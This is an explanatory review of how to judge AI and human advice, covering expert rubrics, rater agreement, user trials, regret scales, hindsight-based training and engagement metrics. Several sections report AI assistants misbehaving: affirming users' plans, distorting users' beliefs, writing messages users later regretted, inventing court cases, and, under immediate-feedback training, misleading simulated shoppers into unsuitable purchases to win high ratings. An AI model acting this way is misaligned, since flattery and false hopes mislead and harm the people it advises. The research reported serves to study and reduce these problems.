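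*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on real questions about medicines, and the physicians did better. ChatGPT's answers were longer, with a median of 186 words compared with 77 for the physicians, so expert raters do not always prefer longer answers.

### How to run an expert rating

Shekar's two panels of physicians show why raters should not know the source, but removing the author's name may not be enough. In the study of questions about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of experience tried to identify the chatbot's answers. Two recognised all 70, and the third recognised 69. Researchers can at least ask raters to guess the source, as careful researchers do in sham trials. Editing the answers to a similar length and layout makes guessing harder, but then the experts no longer judge the answer a patient would receive.

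Instead of asking a doctor whether an answer is good, evaluators can use a written rubric that lists what a good answer should do or avoid. One criterion might be that the answer tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Most of the conversations came from AI models, so they may not resemble the questions that patients ask.

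The points for each criterion affect which answers score highest. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, gives 6 points for meeting one of its safety criteria and deducts 5 for failing it, but deducts only 1 for poor formatting, so a neat but dangerous answer cannot score well. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that falls below a threshold of 10.

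Rubrics can still favour long answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 AI summaries from Google's search results, using 41,180 criteria. About 70% of the criteria described something to include and the rest something to avoid, so a summary that includes more information has more chances to earn points. The experts who answered the *WHBench* questions wrote 94 words on average, while AI models typically write 200 to 500. To deal with this, HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

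Physicians do not have time to apply tens of thousands of criteria to every new model's answers, so HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion with those of physicians. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 if the grader matches the physicians every time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 answers. Both scores are well below 1, but they are roughly as high as physicians' agreement with one another.

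### How well experts agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Agreement of 77.5% sounds high, but some of it would happen by luck. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two people who chose "met" at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. A common measure called kappa removes this part:

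kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Figures elsewhere in medicine are similar. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a kappa of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference standard 75% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for borderline cases.

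Differences between harsh and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between grading criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over those in between. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the patient's question lacked information or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Clearer test questions should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

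Averaging over more experts does more. If r is the reliability of one rater, then the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.36, the reliability of the average rating is 0.53 for two raters, 0.74 for five and 0.85 for ten. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular answer is safe should therefore ask several doctors. A company comparing two models over thousands of conversations needs fewer raters per conversation, because individual differences between raters largely average out, although errors they share do not.

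### Lay people and clinicians rating the same answers

Most studies collect ratings from either experts or lay people. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, had both groups rate two AI tools for emergency triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Both tools used a language model with written instructions, and one also had fixed rules. Two critical care clinicians rated the tools' output on 40 cases based on hospital records, using a six-point scale. Two people without clinical training rated the parts about communication with the patient.

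Both pairs preferred the tool without the fixed rules on all six aspects of communication. That tool was also better at triage in a separate test on 10,030 cases. It chose the correct level of urgency 57.5% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the tool with rules, and underestimated the urgency in 13.1% of cases, compared with 29.8%. A hospital that relied on either pair's preference would have picked the more accurate tool.

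The two pairs hardly agreed on individual ratings, though. The correlation between the clinicians' scores and the non-clinicians' was 0.13 for the tool without rules and −0.12 for the one with them. This may partly be because the clinicians gave the better tool close to full marks almost every time, which leaves little variation to compare. With only two people in each group, personal taste could also explain much of the disagreement.

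The two raters without clinical training gave the tool with rules 4.30 for its use of medical jargon, and the two clinicians gave it 5.00. People who already know the terms are less likely to notice that a patient would not know them. The lay raters also rated the tool 0.94 points lower for trust. The clinicians rated it 1.08 points lower for relevance, perhaps because it takes training to see that a question or remark is irrelevant to the patient's problem. The tool with rules, whose output was shorter, scored better on a standard readability formula, but both pairs of raters found it less clear.

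An older test suggests that experts and non-experts can disagree widely about whether answers are correct. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues had both groups judge 94 ChatGPT-4.0 answers to people trying to diagnose themselves. The groups agreed on 34% of the answers, and both judged 31% correct. If both figures cover the same answers, both groups rejected about 3% and disagreed on the remaining two thirds.

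Lay readers can judge better than experts whether they understood an answer. This matters for benefit as well as appeal, since a correct answer that a patient misreads may do no good. Only lay readers can report whether they felt heard. But the label on an answer can influence these reports. In the repeat of the 2023 forum study, people gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed came from a physician, whoever had written them. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician. It might be more useful to ask lay readers what they think an answer recommends they do, since a researcher can compare their responses with what it actually recommends.

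### Legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found a similar preference for AI among lay readers of legal advice. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on real questions from Reddit. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and so did three lawyers who specialised in these areas, without seeing its answers. Readers rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

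| | ChatGPT | Lawyers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 (0.24 to 0.74) |
| Source hidden, repeated (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The intervals for the hidden-source groups come from the published test statistics. The preference for the chatbot's advice was small but held up in the preregistered repeat. It mostly disappeared when people could see who had written the advice, and the largest change was a rise in ratings of the lawyers' advice. A third experiment, with 110 people, found that readers could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance. They may have noticed a difference in style and still preferred the chatbot's.

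The published examples show how much the choice between ChatGPT's answer and a lawyer's can matter. One person asked for advice after their council rejected the colour and material of a new fence. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence of permitted height normally needs no planning permission, and that the law limits colour and material only in special cases, such as a conservation area. A reader who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. Another person asked about a traffic ticket. ChatGPT repeated the name the user had given for the law and treated the offence as obstructing the road. The lawyer suspected that the notice referred to a different Act, with a possible fine of up to £1,000.

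But examples like these do not measure accuracy. Schneiders and colleagues tested which advice lay readers would act on and did not have independent lawyers grade the answers, so the experiment cannot show how often readers preferred the worse advice. One of the three lawyers was on the research team, and all three worked unpaid and were asked for brief answers, which may have made their advice less helpful than what a client would get.

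Earlier work found that OpenAI models could answer tax law questions accurately, but not as well as expert tax lawyers. Experts can also miss fluent mistakes. In a US case against the airline Avianca, a lawyer submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

### What happens when people use the answers

Lay and expert ratings leave out the conversation in which a person explains a problem and decides what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this stage with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

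The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used web search or their own knowledge. Each person imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

Given the full scenario directly, the three models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, with no detectable difference from the control group. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was much wider for naming a relevant condition.

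| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a person | about 69% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using AI (interval 1.45 to 2.13). That puts the control group's success rate at a little under half.

Some of the loss came from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, though in seven of those the person added more later. The rest of the loss came after the model had replied. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct, and people were hardly better than the model at picking the right ones. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms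 of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in some scenarios a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the people with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

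The participants were not ill and may have taken less care than a worried patient would. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, so a web search had a good chance of finding the right answer. The data are from August to October 2024, so the three models are now old.

Newer models do better in tests without users. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a 2026 study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical tools on several medical benchmarks. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison of three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety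 errors, mostly in the high-risk cases. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people who use them will make better decisions.

A model that asks more questions might recover some of the missing information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot designed to do this, which its developers compared with other versions in interviews with 33 people in the United States. Training the user may also help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to work with or without an AI model. Those with AI named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which symptoms matter, and they may be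 better at recognising a good suggestion. The diseases were also much harder to guess than those in the British study, so the AI could make a bigger difference.

A trial registration reproduced on the website Syfrah describes a closer repeat of the British study with DeepSeek, a newer Chinese model. The trial randomly assigns lay people to use either DeepSeek or a search engine. It compares their diagnoses and decisions about care with their own first guesses, and with the diagnoses and decisions of the model alone and of doctors.

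## Regret and later choices

An expert panel judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, while patients, clients and shoppers later learn some of the consequences. A researcher can then ask whether they would make the same decision again, or observe what they do next. Both checks are cheap enough to use on ordinary customers, but they depend on how much people have learned about how their decision turned out.

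### Measuring regret

A common measure in medicine is the Decision Regret Scale. OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale*, a page from the Canadian research institute that distributes it, defines regret as distress or remorse after a healthcare decision. Patients say how far they agree, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would choose the same again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Researchers reverse the answers about regret and harm, so that a high number always means more regret, and then calculate

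regret score = 25 × (average answer − 1).

The score runs from 0 (no regret) to 100. The average across 44 studies of real health decisions was 16.5, so most groups of patients report little regret.

Labels attached to the scores can mislead. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports that the scale has no standard cut-off, but that researchers commonly treat a score above 25 as important regret. Suppose a patient agrees, though not strongly, that the decision was right and wise and that they would make it again. They disagree that they regret it and are neutral about whether it harmed them. Four answers count as 2 and one as 3, so the average is 2.2 and the score is 30. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy*, a study of kidney patients who had weight-loss surgery, classes that score as moderate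 to strong regret, although the patient denied having any.

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, tested the scale on four groups of patients facing different decisions. Regret correlated with satisfaction with the decision at −0.40 to −0.60, but with overall quality of life at only −0.25 to −0.27. The weaker link is unsurprising, because quality of life depends on much besides one decision. The same biases may affect both a patient's satisfaction and their regret.

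Some people also feel regret more readily than others. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, gave the scale to Italian students who imagined everyday choices, such as whether to go for a walk or pay a tax bill. Students who said they decided carefully and rationally reported more regret, and those who put decisions off or made them on impulse reported less. If that holds for real decisions, an adviser with careful clients could have a worse regret score than one whose clients delay decisions or make them on impulse.

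### What regret misses

People feel regret when they can picture a better alternative, but often they can't. In the survey *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in the United States*, 38% of adults had experienced a false alarm, a test that wrongly suggested cancer. More than 40% of them called it very scary or the scariest time of their lives, yet 98% were glad they had taken the test. Schwartz, one of the researchers, suggested in Dartmouth Medicine's *Vital Signs* that relief at not having cancer hides the possibility that the testing and fear were unnecessary. They may have been right to be glad, since the test could have found a cancer, but their gladness is almost no evidence of whether screening saves lives. Measuring that takes a trial that counts deaths.

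The opposite error is to regret a good decision that turned out badly. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of decisions about fertility before cancer treatment, distinguishes two sources of regret: blaming oneself for deciding badly, and learning that another choice would have worked out better. A patient who regrets the outcome may have no reason to blame herself for the decision.

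Comparing regret rates between groups can correct for individual bad luck. Suppose an operation goes well for 90 patients in 100, and leaving the condition alone goes well for 70. If everyone who does badly regrets the decision, 10% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients will have regrets, so the better choice has the lower regret rate. But a failed operation is obvious, whereas the harm from doing nothing may develop slowly. If only a quarter of the untreated patients who do badly trace it to their decision, their regret rate is 7.5%, and doing nothing looks better than the operation.

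The date of the survey matters for a similar reason. Diotaiuti and colleagues cite research in which people mostly regretted things they had done when looking back over a short period, but more often regretted things they had not done when looking back over a long one. A survey soon after the decision may therefore overstate regret about having the operation. Regret might also change as patients recover or adapt, but *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports that the original validation of the scale did not test how stable the scores were over time.

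### Regret in conversations with Claude

AI assistants give advice on so many subjects that nobody could survey every user a month later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of harm and regret within the conversations. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, which meant that they did not have to read users' chats. A small model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for three risks:

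- **Beliefs:** Claude might distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a suspicion that the police and the user's relatives were conspiring against them.
- **Values:** the user might hand over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user might hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude had written word for word.

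Each rating had four levels, from none to severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

Severe risks were rare. The most common kind, risks to beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of conversations about software.

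These are called risks because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Still, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had taken up a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to come back and say so.

To compare these harms with satisfaction, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was the same across subjects, so it is not only a result of people rating personal chats more generously than technical ones.

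The results differed when the harm seemed to have happened. The share of thumbs-up was well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that was not really their own, but still above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret, which users often expressed in the conversations about actions. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then complained that "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, even after ending relationships or losing money.

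A message to a partner usually gets a reply within hours, and an angry reply shows the sender that sending the message was a mistake. Someone who believes they are under surveillance may never get such evidence that they are wrong, especially if they take every coincidence as further proof. Users' regret therefore corrected the ratings only for harm they could see.

The low ratings are weaker evidence than they appear because the classifier partly relied on regret to identify bad actions. It would probably have missed a user who sent an equally unwise message and was pleased with it. The comparison confirms that people who say they regret something rate it badly, but cannot show what share of harmful actions lead to regret.

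### Does training reward such answers?

High ratings matter more if developers train models on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will choose. Because theirs had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it did not simply reproduce users' thumbs-up ratings.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a harmful answer, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. In a method called best-of-N, the preference model scores N of these answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that the preference model scores highly. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement would therefore rise with N if the preference model favoured such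 answers, and fall if it scored them lower.

The share hardly changed. The preference model did not reward these answers much or discourage them, so training on it would probably leave the problem about the same. This is better than the raw ratings suggested, but an assistant that already gives such answers would need some other signal to stop.

The researchers list several limits. The 360 conversations were artificial and chosen to be difficult. The model that graded the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, so the real effect may be smaller than the measured one. The user ratings apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to rate, and cannot show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. All the data concern Claude, and other assistants behave differently and attract different users.

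### Training on hindsight

Developers could also ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Someone who wrongly believes that a television has the feature they need will be pleased with the chat and buy the television, so training on immediate ratings rewards the assistant for raising false hopes.

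Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice could be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. Their method has five steps:

1. An assistant advises a simulated shopper, played by another language model. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" works out what happens next, for example that the television lacks the required resolution.
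4. The simulated shopper, now knowing the outcome, compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
5. The developers train the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

With ordinary immediate feedback, step 3 is missing. The difference between the two signals is roughly this:

immediate rating = average benefit over the outcomes that the shopper expects after the chat

hindsight rating = average benefit over the outcomes that the world model simulates without seeing the chat

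The world model can be wrong, but its mistakes do not depend on what the assistant told the shopper, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. In the simple model, hindsight removes the part of appeal that comes from false expectations, but a pleasant manner can still raise the rating.

Liang and colleagues gave a score of −1 when a shopper bought a product that lacked what they required, and 0 when the shopper bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when one was available for $1,000 scored 0.625. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 comparisons of each kind, and converted satisfaction to a scale from −1 to 1.

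| Training signal | Satisfaction | Benefit to simulated shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the shoppers bought something that lacked what they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. In the last row, even a small, less accurate world model made the average benefit positive.

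The researchers then tested assistants based on a newer small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 real people, who shopped for imaginary products with a given requirement in mind. Participants rated the chat, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chat again, and could return the product. The researchers measured regret by whether participants returned the product.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
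|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not clearly differ between the two assistants, but the second ratings, the benefit and the returns all favoured the one trained on hindsight. This is the most direct evidence here that a difference can appear in later ratings even when it is absent from earlier ones. The result depended on participants learning one decisive fact about their purchase within minutes. Participants who bought nothing learned no such fact, so their second ratings would not have shown if an assistant had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product.

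Advice on pensions or careers would need a much longer simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that if each future step counts γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after N steps can misjudge the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (best reward per step − worst reward per step) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 10. Simulating ten steps leaves a possible error of 3.1, and simulating fifty reduces it to 0.05. The proof assumes that the simulated steps are right, which is harder when consequences depend on one another over many years. The researchers acknowledge that such complex situations would need a more adaptive simulation.

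The benefits carried over to some other tasks. Training on shopping alone raised a Llama-3-8B model's average accuracy from 0.44 to 0.50 on a set of tests about made-up information, whereas immediate feedback left it at 0.43.

### Quitting, returning, paying and switching

When participants returned a product, the researchers learned what they chose as well as what they thought. Choices have an advantage over ratings because a wrong choice leaves the chooser worse off. Someone who pays for a second month of an app expects it to be worth at least the price. Someone who switches to a rival expects the rival to be better, and someone who quits expects to be better off without either.

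Later choices show which of the available options people expect to be best for them. Those expectations may be wrong, as they perhaps were for some of the programmers who refused to work without AI.

Lock-in weakens the evidence further. Suppose that a service gives its user 5 points of benefit a month, a rival would give 6, and moving costs 20 points of effort, such as transferring records and learning a new system. Over a year the user would gain only 12 points by moving, so staying is sensible. More generally, people stay as long as

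(rival's monthly benefit − current monthly benefit) × months of use < cost of switching.

A low rate of switching may show only that switching is hard. In a town with one hospital, a patient's return shows only that the hospital seems better than no treatment. Habit has a similar effect even when switching is easy, because a person who opens an app every morning may not be making a choice. Cancellations are often more informative than renewals because people have to do something to cancel, although some cancel because the service has worked.

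One remedy is to interrupt the habit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median was about $100, which suggests that people value the service highly. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users who would accept $102 and paid them to deactivate for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

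People paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent part of it watching television alone and part with friends and family. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. They also reported slightly higher wellbeing, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook over a fifth less than the control group, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

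After a month away, some people evidently learned that they needed Facebook less than they had thought. Judging by their earlier daily visits would have overstated its benefit to them, but most went back, so the result doesn't show that it had no benefit. The experiment left out people who wanted more than $102 to stay off Facebook, who probably valued it most. It also could not be blinded, and people who have just given something up for a month may like to think that it did them good.

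### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Someone may also use a product mainly because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The researchers first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, for fellow students at the university to leave as well.

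| Question | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $59 | would need $47 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |

These are averages, and the questions involved real money. Judged by the first row, both platforms benefit their users, but judged by the second, the average user would be better off if the platform disappeared from campus. By the second measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

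The two rows are consistent, because a student who leaves alone misses what friends are talking about, and the platform itself creates that loss. A student who keeps using TikTok is right that quitting alone would be worse. But an analyst would be wrong to treat the whole $59 as a benefit that TikTok provides, since part of it reflects the loss from being left out. The study covers students and a four-week break, and the results might differ for a product that connects colleagues or family. Still, it shows why a company can't use retention figures to settle whether a product benefits its users, even when those users are well informed and free to leave. The same question applies to AI tools at work, if some people keep them mainly because their competitors have them.

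### Higher ratings and the same donations

Researchers can also check ratings of advice against what people do after hearing it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who acted as advisers.

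| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| Rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | |
| Agreed with or reassured the person (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | |
| Average donation (95% interval) | £25.80 (£21.90 to £29.70) | £28.30 (£24.50 to £32.20) | £30.40 (£26.20 to £34.50) |

People thought much more highly of the AI, and found its advice more convincing, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from the human advisers. It gave more facts and reasons, and it affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans.

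Maier and colleagues suggest that donations stayed the same because the AI and human advisers gave similar advice. When advisers proposed an amount, the AI averaged £36.70 and the humans £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it moved towards what the person already had in mind, and the best predictor of the final donation was the amount the person had named before the chat.

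The ratings were therefore a poor guide to influence, but the AI's advice may still have been useful. More information can help someone feel settled about a decision without changing it, as a second medical opinion does when it confirms the first. People were slightly more confident in their decision with either adviser than without one, although those differences could be due to chance. There is also no correct amount to give, and a larger donation would have helped the charity but not necessarily the person who took the advice.

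An unchanged average can also hide changes in both directions. During the chat, a few people raised or lowered their donation by more than £50, and each may have had a good reason. The study also does not rule out a moderate effect on the average. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, with an interval of roughly £10 less to £1 more (calculated from the published test statistic), so the AI might have reduced donations by as much as a third. To find out whether the advice helped, the researchers would need to use a decision with a better and a worse answer, like the choice between two index funds, or ask people later whether they still agreed with what they had done.

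## Platforms that changed their metrics to capture user value

Video sites and social networks record people's choices and use them to decide what to show next. Several large platforms came to doubt that clicks and viewing time showed what users valued, and changed what they measured. Much of the evidence on the effects of these changes comes from the companies' own publications or leaked internal documents.

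### How a feed chooses what to show

When someone opens an app, a ranking system chooses from a large pool of posts or videos. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this person is to click on each item, reply to it or keep watching it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of a typical system as a weighted sum of such predictions. A simple version would be

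score = a × chance of a click + b × expected minutes watched + c × chance of a reply + d × chance of a good survey answer.

The platform asks only a few people for survey answers, so a model predicts everyone else's. Suppose the system is choosing between two videos.

| Prediction | Catchy video | Useful video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 30% | 10% |
| Expected minutes watched | 1 | 1.5 |
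| Chance of a reply | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a good survey answer | 20% | 50% |

With weights of 1 for clicks, 0.2 for minutes, 5 for replies and 0 for surveys, the catchy video scores 0.60 and the useful one 0.45. If the platform raises the survey weight to 1, the scores become 0.80 and 0.95, and the useful video ranks first.

A company can also change its metric without changing these weights. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights from three other kinds of metric: the results that decide whether a new feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks; a team's goals over six to twelve months; and company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users.

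### Why engagement can mislead

Engagement means the actions a user takes on an item, such as clicking, replying or viewing, and users make these choices hundreds of times a day. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that relies on engagement to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would be safer.

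In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences define benefit. Suppose each video takes time worth 1 point and gives 2 points of benefit while the user still wants to watch. After each video there is a 10% chance that the user has had enough, so the user watches ten worthwhile videos on average. Later videos bring no benefit, but some videos are so catchy that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next. If a proportion p of videos are this catchy, a user who has had enough will watch another p ÷ (1 − p) videos on average before leaving.

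| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Extra videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More satisfying, so users want 18 videos | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Catchier, p = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 11 videos to 19, so a platform that measured only session length could not distinguish between them. If p rose to 0.92, the net benefit would be −1.5, and a user who expected this would stop opening the app. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until people suddenly quit.

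Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that more engagement does not always mean more benefit to users, even when the platform wants to make them happy. The model does not estimate how often the two diverge. It also assumes that people's reflective judgments are right, but someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may have needed the rest.

### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. YouTube gives the example of someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who keeps clicking on promising titles but finds only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012), YouTube announced that suggestions would favour videos that kept viewers entertained. The company then counted watch time, including time spent on the videos that followed. It told video makers that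 more viewing was a sign of happier viewers and would also bring more revenue.

YouTube later said that views fell by 20% immediately after the change. At the time, it reported that total viewing time had risen at once, but the news site Softpedia reported that total time had fallen and only the time spent on each video had risen, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube's account is probably more reliable because it had the data, but it published no totals. Business Insider later reported YouTube's claim that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change.

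That growth is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because the company was now trying to raise watch time, and both of the longer sessions in the table above would have raised it. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside the company thought the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In its own account, YouTube concedes that an hour of random videos late at night is worth less than an hour spent learning a language.

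YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that it had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. A model predicts how everyone else would rate the video, and YouTube checks the predictions against real answers it kept out of the training data.

YouTube has not published a test of whether this left viewers better off, but it has published a related result on demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues cite an account in which watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have led YouTube to reject the change. In this case, early watch time was a poor predictor of later watch time, which was evident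 without measuring the benefit to viewers.

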